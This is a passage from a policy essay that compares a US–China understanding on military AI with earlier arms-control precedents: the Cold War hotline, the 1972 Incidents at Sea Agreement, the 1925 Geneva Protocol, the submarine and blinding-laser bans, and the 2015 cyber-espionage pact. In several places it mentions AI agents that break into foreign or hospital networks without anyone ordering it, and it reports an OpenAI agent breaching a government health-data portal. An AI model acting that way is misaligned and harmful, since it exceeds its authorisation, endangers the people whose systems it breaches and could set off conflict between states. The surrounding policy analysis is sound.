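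A breach would also be hard to detect, because a country under missile attack couldn't tell whether a person or a program had ordered the launch. Even if it found out, it would have no agreed text to cite and no agreed consequence to impose. The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the 2024 statement by every one of these tests, even though it covers far more. Its defenders could fairly reply that it has no downside and gives American officials something to quote back at China, though the words they quoted would be Bessent's rather than a Chinese official's.

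### Hotlines and rules at sea

A War on the Rocks article classes the September steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and make rivals' conduct easier to interpret without limiting their arms. It argues that the steps are not arms control because they leave both countries free to build whatever they like, do not change the balance of power, and include no means of verification or enforcement.

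The classic example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. The Cuban Missile Crisis of the previous year had nearly led to nuclear war, and messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline, which at first used teleprinters rather than telephones, let a leader quickly explain something that looked threatening, although it did not remove any missiles. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to investigate an attack on an American ship.

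An AI incident channel would do the same job for software. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China, a newsletter, warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could call Beijing and explain that nobody had ordered it. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call. The channel would be more useful if Washington could also offer evidence that Beijing could check, such as the agent's logs, or help shut the agent down.

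A channel also has to work in a crisis, when a government may not want to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The Soviet hotline, by contrast, lasted and grew. War on the Rocks follows its development to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, which also took on computer incidents in 2013. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The warning concerned deliberate conduct rather than an accident, and a channel can't make the other side heed such a warning.

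The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further than a hotline. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and sometimes collided. The agreement barred captains from actions such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in a mock attack, but did not limit how many ships either navy could have. The two navies met every year to go over complaints.

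The 1972 agreement is therefore a promise about use as well as a confidence-building measure, and it looks like a better model for AI than the hotline. It named specific acts, and the victim could detect a breach, because a captain can see another ship pointing its guns at him. The Shenzhen understanding has neither feature. A closer equivalent for AI might be a rule against letting autonomous agents probe certain networks, such as those of hospitals or nuclear forces. The network's owner might notice the probing, but would not know straight away who was responsible.

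Researchers proposed measures of this kind for military AI well before the 2026 summits. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, suggested that such measures could create standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems. It argued that all countries have an interest in avoiding a war nobody intended. But a state can drop these measures when relations worsen, which is when they are needed most. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a similar arrangement, the Vienna Document.

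### What to ask for next

Experts disagree about what the talks should achieve, including when the two sides should use the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

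Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for health data. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a call, while Chan's might not have. A low threshold would give each side practice in using the channel and more information about what is going wrong, but it would force companies and governments to admit embarrassing failures to a rival. A high threshold would be easier to accept, but the first call might then come during a crisis, between officials who had never used the channel.

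Triolo also points out that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Such reporting would work much less well for open-weight models than for closed ones. If someone in a third country runs a downloaded Chinese model that then attacks an American network, Moonshot or DeepSeek would have nothing to report, and Beijing might learn of the attack from Washington.

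A more ambitious approach is to limit how AI develops. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants stricter regulation of the most advanced systems and thinks it would require cooperation between the United States and China. Such a limit could address dangers that promises about use would not, including harm from systems that nobody had chosen to misuse. But Trump has rejected it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

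Many of those who share McGuire's caution would settle for technical talks. The Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises based on imagined accidents, and agreement on basic terms. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest gain is a conversation about how each side sees the risks.

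Even technical talks would run into politics. MacCarthy and Schonander say that to get the discussions on the right path, the two sides need to address open-source models, Chinese access to American models and export controls on chips, among other questions. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would rather discuss chips in separate meetings because this might improve the atmosphere. The events of November suggest that keeping chips separate will be hard. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent defended those restrictions in the same interview in which he announced the military understanding.

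Technical talks and limits on military use could support each other. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and that governments should do "this homework before paying a terrible price". Officers from both countries could work through such scenarios together without revealing their systems. They could start with the cases that Bessent's wording leaves open, such as the automatic missile defence or the officer with two hundred targets to approve, and find out whether the two governments agree on what counts as a breach.

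## Poison gas: the 1925 ban on use without a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left every country free to make and store it. The protocol is still in force and has 146 member states. It resembles a promise about the use of AI more closely than most arms agreements do, because its negotiators turned to banning use only after they had failed to find a way to control the material.

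The delegates who met in Geneva in 1925 had come to regulate the arms trade. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how the American delegation proposed banning the export of gases meant for war. But many of the gases used in the First World War were also ordinary industrial chemicals, and nobody could say which shipments were weapons. Countries without a chemical industry complained that the ban would leave them unable to respond to a neighbour that had one. In Washington in 1922, a committee of the great powers had already concluded that governments could not stop research into new gases or restrict the manufacture of those with peacetime uses. The delegates in Geneva settled for a general promise not to use gas, and at Poland's insistence they extended it to bacteria.

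### What the Protocol left legal

The Protocol forbids armies to use "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war, or any liquid, material or device that works in a similar way. A narrower ban from 1899 had failed. Several governments, including Germany's, had renounced projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, German troops released about 160 tonnes of chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, and the wind carried it towards the Allied lines (the figure is from EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*). Germany could claim to have kept its promise because the gas was not delivered by projectiles. The 1925 wording covered gas however it was released, though governments continued to argue about whether "other gases" included tear gas.

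The 1925 Geneva Protocol left it legal to develop, make and stockpile gas. Its members agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as making the Protocol a contract. If one side in a war uses gas, the other may reply with gas. The Protocol also does not stop a member from using gas against a state that has not joined, a colony or a rebel army.

Many governments said this explicitly when they joined. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol bound it only towards other members, and would stop binding it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, concludes that such reservations turned the Protocol into a ban on using these weapons first. The Protocol also has no means of verification. A government that wanted to deter gas attacks therefore had reason to keep gas of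 its own.

### Who used gas, and against whom

Italy joined the Protocol in 1928. Italian troops invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Ethiopia as joining on 7 October. The ban on using gas therefore bound both countries when the gas attacks began that December. *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023) recounts that Mussolini had planned for the attacks before the invasion and took personal responsibility for the decision. His commanders turned to gas after an Ethiopian counterattack. Italian aircraft sprayed mustard gas, a liquid that blisters skin and lungs, from pipes on their wings. TIME's *Dew of Death* reports that one British Red Cross unit treated 3,000 gas patients in March 1936, about 60 of whom died.

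Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with, so it complained to the League of Nations, but the great powers blocked its requests. In October 1935, before Italy had used any gas, the League had condemned it for the invasion by fifty votes to one and begun preparing sanctions. The sanctions left out oil, and the League dropped them in July 1936. Italy therefore faced almost no additional penalty for breaking the Protocol.

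The Protocol's contractual form also gave Italy an excuse. According to a 1936 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, the Italian journalist Virginio Gayda argued that the Protocol did not rule out reprisals, that any Italian use of gas would have been a response to Ethiopian atrocities, and that only a directly injured member had the right to act. He was right that the Protocol left room for retaliation, but only the use of gas, not other atrocities, released a member from the ban.

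Japan signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so it had no treaty obligation when it used gas against Chinese troops after invading in 1937. China had joined in 1929 but could not retaliate with gas. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt warned that the United States would respond with gas if Japan continued. Japanese forces kept using gas in China for some time afterwards but used almost none against Americans. The prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes trial did not pursue the gas attacks.

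The United States was not a member either; it joined in 1975. Neither country owed the other anything under the Protocol, yet they did not fight each other with gas. Italy used gas against Ethiopia even though the Protocol bound both countries. In these two cases, the ability to retaliate, not treaty membership, predicts whether gas was used.

Germany, Britain, France, Italy and the Soviet Union fit the same pattern. All had joined by 1930, and the major belligerents entered the Second World War expecting gas and prepared to use it, but none used it against another on any large scale. In 1942, however, German forces used gas or toxic smoke to kill Soviet soldiers and civilians trapped in quarry tunnels in Crimea. The Soviet Union could have retaliated but did not, perhaps because the attack was small and hidden. Moral objections can't explain Germany's restraint on the battlefield, since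 its government was murdering prisoners with gas in its death camps on an enormous scale.

Iraq and Iran had both been parties to the Protocol for half a century when Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s. Common estimates put Iranian casualties from these weapons at about 100,000. For most of the war, Iran had little or no ability to respond with chemical weapons of its own. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks, and the Security Council condemned them but imposed no sanctions. In January 1989, after the war, governments met in Paris and reaffirmed the Protocol, but their declaration did not name Iraq. Two years later, Iraq still had chemical weapons but did not use them against an American-led coalition. President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein of the strongest possible response if he did.

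Syria joined the Protocol in 1968, but its government later used gas against its own population in a civil war. NTI considers civil wars outside the Protocol's original text, though many lawyers now think the ban has become customary law and applies to them too. The rebels could not retaliate with gas, so any punishment had to come from outsiders. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the 1993 convention that bans possession of chemical weapons and gave up its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Its forces later used chlorine, and sarin again. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. These attacks destroyed some buildings and aircraft. President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024, for reasons that had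 little to do with gas.

### When restraint pays

A short inequality captures much of this record. Let g be what a government expects to gain by using gas, p the chance that others will identify it as the attacker, and L the loss it would then suffer from retaliation, whether through gas, bombs or sanctions. The government abstains when

p × L > g

Suppose a government would gain 10 units from using gas and has a 0.9 chance of being identified, since the victim in a war usually knows whose aircraft are overhead. If the opponent has its own gas and could inflict a loss of 50, the expected loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45, which is far more than the gain, so the government doesn't use gas. If the opponent has no gas and could inflict a loss of only 5, mostly through protests and weak sanctions, the expected loss is 4.5 and the government uses gas.

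Dividing both sides by L shows that the chance of identification must be greater than g/L to deter an attack. Against the armed opponent, this is 10/50, or 0.2. Against the unarmed one, it is 10/5, or 2, which is impossible because a probability can't be higher than 1. Better proof that Italy was using gas would therefore not have helped Ethiopia unless somebody had also been willing to punish Italy. With a 0.9 chance of identification, outsiders would have had to raise Italy's loss from 5 to more than 11.

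The model wrongly assumes that the gain from using gas is the same against every opponent. Britain had issued gas masks to most of its population by the start of the Second World War, while most Ethiopian soldiers had no protection. Countries that could make gas were usually also the ones that could defend against it, so an attacker had less to gain from using gas on them and more reason to fear retaliation. The historical record does not show how much of the restraint in Europe came from that fear and how much from a belief that gas would achieve little.

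Many officers did doubt the usefulness of gas. It drifts with the wind, contaminates ground that one's own troops need to cross, and requires special shells, clothing and training. The German army of 1940 relied on speed, and gas would have slowed it. An army that dislikes a weapon for such reasons neglects to prepare to use it, and is then even less able to use it well in a crisis. None of this appears in p, L or g unless one stretches "gain" to include it.

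The model also leaves out moral aversion. Roosevelt publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. By 1945 Japan could hardly have retaliated against American cities or troops on any scale, and gas would have been effective against soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands. The model predicts that the United States would have used gas in these conditions, but it did not. Aversion varied among leaders, however. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas and dismissed the moral objections. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas.

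Leaders also act on the retaliation they expect, which may differ from what the enemy can deliver. Germany had invented nerve agents that the Allies did not have, but German leaders feared that the Allies had them too. This overestimate of L helped prevent a gas war, but an underestimate could have started one.

It is hard to say what the Protocol itself added. It failed to protect Ethiopia, China or Iran, so it was plainly not enough to stop a determined attacker with a defenceless victim. But it gave governments a simple line between gas and no gas, which is easier to keep to than an understanding about how much gas is too much. EUISS notes that no later war used gas on a scale similar to the First World War. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because many later wars were fought against opponents with no gas.

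### From use to possession

A promise that depends on retaliation protects the countries that keep the weapon. Other countries have to rely on their enemies' conscience or on help from outsiders. According to Zanders, the debates of 1925 had already shown that only a worldwide ban on making gas could remove the threat for everyone. But the conference had no mandate to negotiate disarmament. States banned the possession of biological weapons 47 years later, and of chemical weapons 68 years later.

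The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by requiring members to destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them (treaty text in Alva Myrdal Centre, *CWC*). Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check members' declarations and watch the destruction. By July 2023 members had destroyed everything they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Under both conventions, members promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaty forbids, so an enemy's breach no longer releases them from their obligations.

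Under a ban on possession, a government that wants to cheat has to build a stockpile before it can use one, which takes time and may expose it. Its neighbours also no longer need gas of their own to feel safe. But even under such a ban, Syria kept some of its capability hidden, and no treaty could deprive it of chlorine.

The ban on use probably helped bring about these later treaties. Zanders argues that the Protocol laid the foundations for eliminating gas and germ weapons by making them illegitimate, and NTI also describes it as the basis for both conventions. The claim is plausible, because a government finds it easier to give up a weapon it has already promised not to use first. Iraq's gas attacks on Iran also showed negotiators that the existing promise did little to protect a country that could not retaliate. But getting from the Protocol to both conventions took most of a century,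 during which there were at least three major gas campaigns, so this history gives little reason to expect that a promise about AI use will soon lead to something stronger.

### Weapons defined by purpose

The negotiators of the 1993 convention wanted to outlaw chemical weapons without closing down the chemical industry, the same problem that had blocked the export ban in 1925. Their solution, the general purpose criterion, grew out of the League of Nations' technical work after the Geneva conference.

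Article II of the convention, published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It classes every such chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only as long as "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that do not depend on poisoning people; and law enforcement, including riot control.

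So toxic chemicals are prohibited by default, and a government needs a legitimate reason to hold one. The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors use the convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine what to monitor, but the lists do not limit what counts as a weapon.

A test based only on intention would be easy to abuse, because any government can claim a peaceful purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, explains that the requirement about types and quantities guards against this. A laboratory could plausibly need a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but an army could not plausibly need fifty tonnes of it for any peaceful purpose. Inspectors can weigh a chemical and compare the amount with what the stated purpose would need, even though they can't observe the purpose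 itself.

This works least well for chlorine. Water companies and manufacturers everywhere use it, and it becomes a weapon only when somebody releases it to hurt people. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on Zanders's blog The Trench, puts world production at more than 55 million tonnes a year and says this volume makes any inspection system impossible. Chlorine therefore appears on none of the three lists. The convention still forbids using it as a weapon, but for chlorine its members again depend on a promise about use, with investigators who arrive after an attack.

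### What carries over to software

The idea of defining a weapon by its purpose is quite easy to apply to AI. Two governments could agree to forbid directing an AI agent to break into a foreign hospital's network, but let the hospital's own staff run the same model to look for weaknesses.

The check on types and quantities works poorly for AI models. An inspector can infer something about an owner's plans from fifty tonnes of sarin, but not from fifty copies of a model file, because the owner can make fifty copies from one in an afternoon. Destruction is also harder to verify than it is for a shell that an inspector has watched burn, because a deleted file may survive on a disk in another building.

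Computing power might partly replace quantity as a measure, because running thousands of agents at once takes data centres full of chips, which governments can count more easily than files. But a data centre that runs hacking agents at night may serve ordinary customers during the day, so its size is poor evidence of its purpose. Things built for an attack would be better evidence, such as hidden access to another country's power grid together with an agent prepared to exploit it. The model itself is more like chlorine than sarin, because it has ordinary uses everywhere and becomes a weapon only when someone uses it as one.

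Retaliation also works differently because the attacker can be harder to identify. The United States and China are armed opponents in this field, which favours restraint between them. But victims of wartime gas attacks could usually tell who had attacked them, while an intrusion by an AI agent can come through rented servers in a third country. In the earlier example, an armed opponent deterred an attack as long as p stayed above 0.2. If a government thinks it has only a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is too small to deter it from attacking even an opponent that could hit back hard.

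Open-weight models both strengthen and weaken deterrence. Ethiopia had no easy way to get mustard gas in 1935, but a small country today can download a capable model and may be able to retaliate with it, which raises L for a potential attacker. Because others can download the same model, there are also more possible culprits after every attack, which lowers p. Some of those culprits may be criminal groups, which have no territory or government to retaliate against. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the victim has the skilled staff and computing power to make a threat of retaliation believable, and most countries that resemble the Ethiopia of 1935 do not have them.

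Copying the Protocol's contract without changes would be dangerous. A government whose troops came under gas attack could be fairly sure that somebody had ordered it. But an AI agent might break into a foreign network without orders, and under a rule like the 1925 one, the victim could treat this as a first use and consider itself free to respond. A promise between Washington and Beijing would need a step between one side's breach and the other's release from the promise, perhaps a call on the incident channel they agreed to in September and a fixed period for producing evidence.

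Armies' unfamiliarity with gas helped keep it off the battlefield in 1940, and that may be the hardest condition to reproduce with AI. Gas needed equipment and training that armies used for nothing else, so officers who disliked it could let their preparations lapse. AI is useful to armed forces for maintenance, translation and planning, so they will have it running and staff trained to use it whether or not they intend to break a promise.

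## Submarines and blinding lasers: one ban that failed and one that held

Submarines and lasers were in everyday military use when governments restricted them, and in this respect AI is more like them than like gas. The London Protocol of 1936 set rules for submarines attacking merchant ships, but Germany, Britain and the United States had all stopped following it by the end of 1941. A protocol adopted in Vienna in 1995 forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, and nobody has confirmed that an army has used one since.

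### A rule that brought submarines to the surface

Under the traditional law of naval warfare, a warship could stop and search an enemy merchant ship and in some circumstances sink it, but had to look after the people on board. In a 1930 treaty, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed that submarines must follow the same law. They confirmed this in November 1936, shortly before the rest of the treaty expired, and Germany accepted the rule 17 days later. The Soviet Union joined in February 1937, according to the UK government's list of the parties, *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*.

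The rule's text is in Wilson's *The Submarine and Place of Safety*, an American lawyer's comment from early in the Second World War. A submarine may not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in "a place of safety". Lifeboats count only if land or another vessel is close enough, given the sea and weather, to keep the people in them safe. A ship loses this protection if it persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Wilson thought the crew should face no more danger than before the attack, and that a submarine would hardly count as a place of safety.

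A submarine's main advantage is that it can hide, and a captain who obeyed the rule had to give that up. He had to surface, signal the ship to stop, search it, and find somewhere for the crew, because the submarine had no room for them. Meanwhile the merchant ship could ram the submarine, shoot at it or radio its position to a warship. A 1932 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that a merchant ship that saw a submarine on the horizon could probably escape. The submarine therefore had to approach underwater and had only a few minutes to make its demand. The article concluded that even if the ship stopped, the submarine could not legally sink it, because there was no safe place for its passengers.

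*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how German submarines at first warned merchant ships before attacking them in the First World War. Britain then armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany began sinking ships without warning in 1915, held back for a time after American protests, and dropped all restraint in January 1917. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines altogether. France and others refused, so governments reaffirmed the rule that submarines must warn merchant ships before attacking, even though it had failed during the war.

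### From London to Pearl Harbor

The first serious breach came within a year of the signing. In 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, officially unidentified submarines attacked merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Most governments believed they were Italian, and Italy had signed the protocol. Nine states met at Nyon in Switzerland, called the attacks piracy without naming Italy, and organised naval patrols. The attacks largely stopped, because the secret campaign was of limited value to Italy and easy to give up.

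On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules. That evening one of them sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than a hundred people, apparently because the submarine's captain mistook the liner for a warship. According to Scharre and Lamberth, within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that were clearly hostile, that sailed without lights near Britain, or that used their radios when stopped. Britain announced on 1 October that it had told its merchant ships to ram submarines if they could. Each step made the next easier to justify, and all sides eventually gave up the rule.

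Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* recounts that the Navy and its lawyers knew this would violate the London Protocol and had prepared justifications, including military necessity and reprisal. Japan imported most of its oil and much of its food by sea, and American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost.

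After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. He testified that he had trained his crews before the war to attack trade under the London rules, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. According to the trial record held by Harvard Law School, his lawyer argued that the 1930 treaty deliberately left out an earlier proposal to prosecute violators.

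The tribunal declined to convict Dönitz over attacks on armed British merchant ships, partly because Britain had made them part of its naval warning network, according to the judgment reproduced on the history website PHDN. It did find that he had violated the protocol by sinking neutral ships in zones Germany had declared, and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. The judges held that a captain who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope". But PHDN's text also shows that they added nothing for these breaches to his ten-year sentence, which he received on other grounds. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

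The judges were right that a captain could always obey the rule by not attacking, but he usually could not obey it and still run an effective campaign against shipping. The protocol survived on paper, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), an entry in a Swedish legal database, lists it as still in force.

### A ban on one kind of laser

By the early 1990s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several were working on lasers to attack eyesight. In January 1995, the American delegate Michael Matheson opposed a ban because he thought it would interfere with legitimate battlefield uses of lasers. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that governments agreed nine months later on a text that avoided most of this interference.

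The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Legal Tools, 1995) prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions, or transferring them to anyone. The ban covers only harm to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary glasses, so a laser meant to damage a periscope or gunsight remains legal, even though it may blind the person looking through it. Governments must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid causing permanent blindness with their other lasers, including training their troops.

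Rangefinders and target designators are therefore legal. So are dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol does not restrict combat laser systems in general and that it allows for accidental blinding. The protocol also does not ban making or storing blinding lasers.

The ban did affect weapons that already existed. In 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco was advertising the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser meant to injure or dazzle enemy soldiers' eyes from up to about three kilometres away. China joined the protocol in 1998, and production reportedly ended around 2000 after about twenty had been made. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser around the time of the Vienna conference. The United States joined the protocol only in 2009, by which time its soldiers were using dazzlers to stop drivers at checkpoints in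 Iraq.

Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that nobody had fielded blinding lasers, although many armed forces could build them. They were probably right, but this is hard to confirm because the protocol provides for no inspections and little is known about what happened to the finished ZM-87s. In 2018 the United States accused China of shining lasers from its base in Djibouti that slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. China denied it. In 2023 the Philippines said a laser from a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of a vessel's crew. China said its crew had used harmless hand-held equipment. Even if both accusations were true, they would not prove a breach, because the injuries were minor or temporary and whether a laser breaches the protocol depends on what it was designed to do.

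### What each ban asked armed forces to give up

Complying with the London Protocol meant giving up far more than complying with the laser ban. Germany's surface fleet was much weaker than Britain's, so submarines were its best chance of cutting off an island that depended on imports. They had to stay hidden to do this, and the German navy had no good substitute for them. An army without blinding lasers can still dazzle enemy soldiers or shoot them. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why blinding an enemy is worse than killing him, but the fact that armies could still kill helps explain why the ban was easy to accept.

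The London rule was quite precise, but a captain had to apply it by looking through a periscope and judging whether a ship was armed and whether its behaviour had forfeited its protection. The laser ban removes most of these decisions from the battlefield, because a soldier whose army never issues him a blinding laser can't use one by mistake or in a panic. The ban is vaguer than the London rule about what it covers, since a government could claim to have designed a powerful laser for use against sensors.

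Violations of the submarine ban, which failed, were easier to detect than violations of the laser ban, which held. Survivors and radio messages revealed when a submarine had sunk a ship without warning, and in wartime it was usually clear which side was responsible. To establish that a laser was designed to blind, investigators might need the weapon itself or its plans. The submarine ban still failed because both sides expected to gain more from sinking ships than they feared losing through retaliation. Governments made the same calculation about using gas.

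### The longer record of arms limits

Scharre and Lamberth compare many more cases, from the medieval popes' ban on crossbows to modern treaties on landmines. They first ask whether states want a limit, which depends mainly on a weapon's military value and on how horrible or destabilising people think it is. They then ask whether a limit can work, which requires that states know exactly what is forbidden, can comply and can check on each other. It also helps if only a few states need to agree.

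They find that complete bans have usually held better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances and not others, which is their most awkward finding for promises about use. The rules on bombing cities failed, as the submarine rules had, and so did later rules meant to keep landmines and incendiary weapons away from civilians. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference. They also find that a ban on a new technology is more likely to succeed if it is based on a weapon's purpose, as the laser ban was, than if it is based on technical details that soon change.

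A general ban on military AI would fail Scharre and Lamberth's test of clarity, because nobody agrees on what counts as AI. A ban on one specific act could be clearer. A promise that a machine will never decide to use nuclear weapons would, like the laser ban, require governments to give up little, and few states have such weapons. But compliance would also be hard to verify, as it is with the laser ban, because a rival could not observe AI's role in nuclear command, as Scharre and Lamberth point out.

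Other rules for AI look more like the London Protocol. Suppose two governments promised that a person would approve every action by the AI agents defending their military networks. If an attacker's agents worked in seconds, waiting for approval would be like surfacing a submarine, because the defender would give up the speed that made its agents useful. Commanders would have a strong incentive to ignore the rule as soon as a war began.

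A promise to keep AI agents out of civilian networks could break down as the submarine rule did. Britain's merchant ships lost much of their protection because they carried guns and reported submarines. Armies now buy computing from the same companies that serve hospitals and banks, so an enemy could argue that a company's data centre had become part of the war.

### Telling military from civilian uses

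Political scientists who study technologies with both military and civilian uses emphasise two other properties. The first is how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors who examine something used everywhere may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Rockets show how much the first property matters. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles. The Soviet Union launched satellites and missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so the United States wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, so American officials could tell them apart in satellite images. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspections.

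Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by then both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites, so inspections would have revealed too much.

Limits on military AI would be hard to verify. A model that finds software flaws for a bank looks the same as one that finds them for an army, and a government that let inspectors examine its military models might expose the systems that depend on them. This suggests that governments should limit behaviour whose effects others can observe, rather than what each side has. But the victim would discover a breach only after the damage was done. Limits on visible behaviour can also fail, as the London Protocol's limits on submarine warfare did.

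A sceptic could object that a few selected cases prove little. Submarines and lasers differ in far more than the four respects compared here, and anyone who knows how a ban ended can find a reason for it. Blinding lasers may seem to have little military value partly because armies made little use of them, but Scharre and Lamberth think they would undoubtedly have had some. Their wider survey reduces the problem of selection but does not remove it, since governments rarely sign bans on the weapons they want most. Sorting every major weapon technology by its dual-use properties avoids choosing cases by hand, but it leaves only five technologies in the group AI seems to belong to. One of the five is biotechnology, which the Biological Weapons Convention covers, and it is debatable whether that convention counts as a failure.

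The objection is a good reason not to predict from these cases whether an AI agreement would hold. It applies to the laser ban as much as to the submarine ban, because the laser ban has not yet been tested in a long war between major powers in which one side was desperate. Every major naval power was likewise still a party to the London Protocol on submarine warfare in August 1939, just before the Second World War.

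## The 2015 Obama–Xi agreement on commercial cyber-espionage

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to help its own country's companies compete. The agreement is the closest precedent for a promise about AI because it involved the same two states, let both keep the software they would need to break it, and prohibited break-ins based on their purpose. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell sharply, but the decline began more than a year before the agreement, and by 2018 the United States was again accusing China of theft.

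### A ban on one purpose

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) records the two governments' agreement that neither will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

Because of the phrase about intent, the agreement did not cover most espionage. Officers from either country could still use the same tools to break into the other's arms manufacturers and learn how their missiles worked. Three months before the summit, the US government had disclosed that hackers had copied personnel records from one of its agencies, and officials suspected China. The agreement would not have forbidden that either. The US government had its own reasons for limiting the agreement this way, since Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had shown how much spying American agencies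 did. Obama said his government did not steal for commercial gain, so by his account the promise did not require the United States to change anything.

Xi described the promise differently. According to the interpreter in *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015), he said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property, but he did not mention commercial advantage. Taken literally, that would also cover the theft of missile designs, though he was probably summarising. He added that China opposed the theft of commercial secrets, which implied that it was not already stealing them.

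The word "knowingly" also mattered, because Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. So the two governments added a weaker promise to police private hackers. Each would answer the other's requests for help, investigate attacks coming from its territory and report back. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review this cooperation, and there would be a hotline for disputes over particular requests.

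### Indictments and a threat of sanctions

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant accused a Chinese military unit, Unit 61398, of stealing from companies for years. China's foreign ministry called such accusations irresponsible and unprofessional. Obama prepared to raise the matter with Xi that June, but Snowden's disclosures weakened his position, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, a security company that had by then bought Mandiant.

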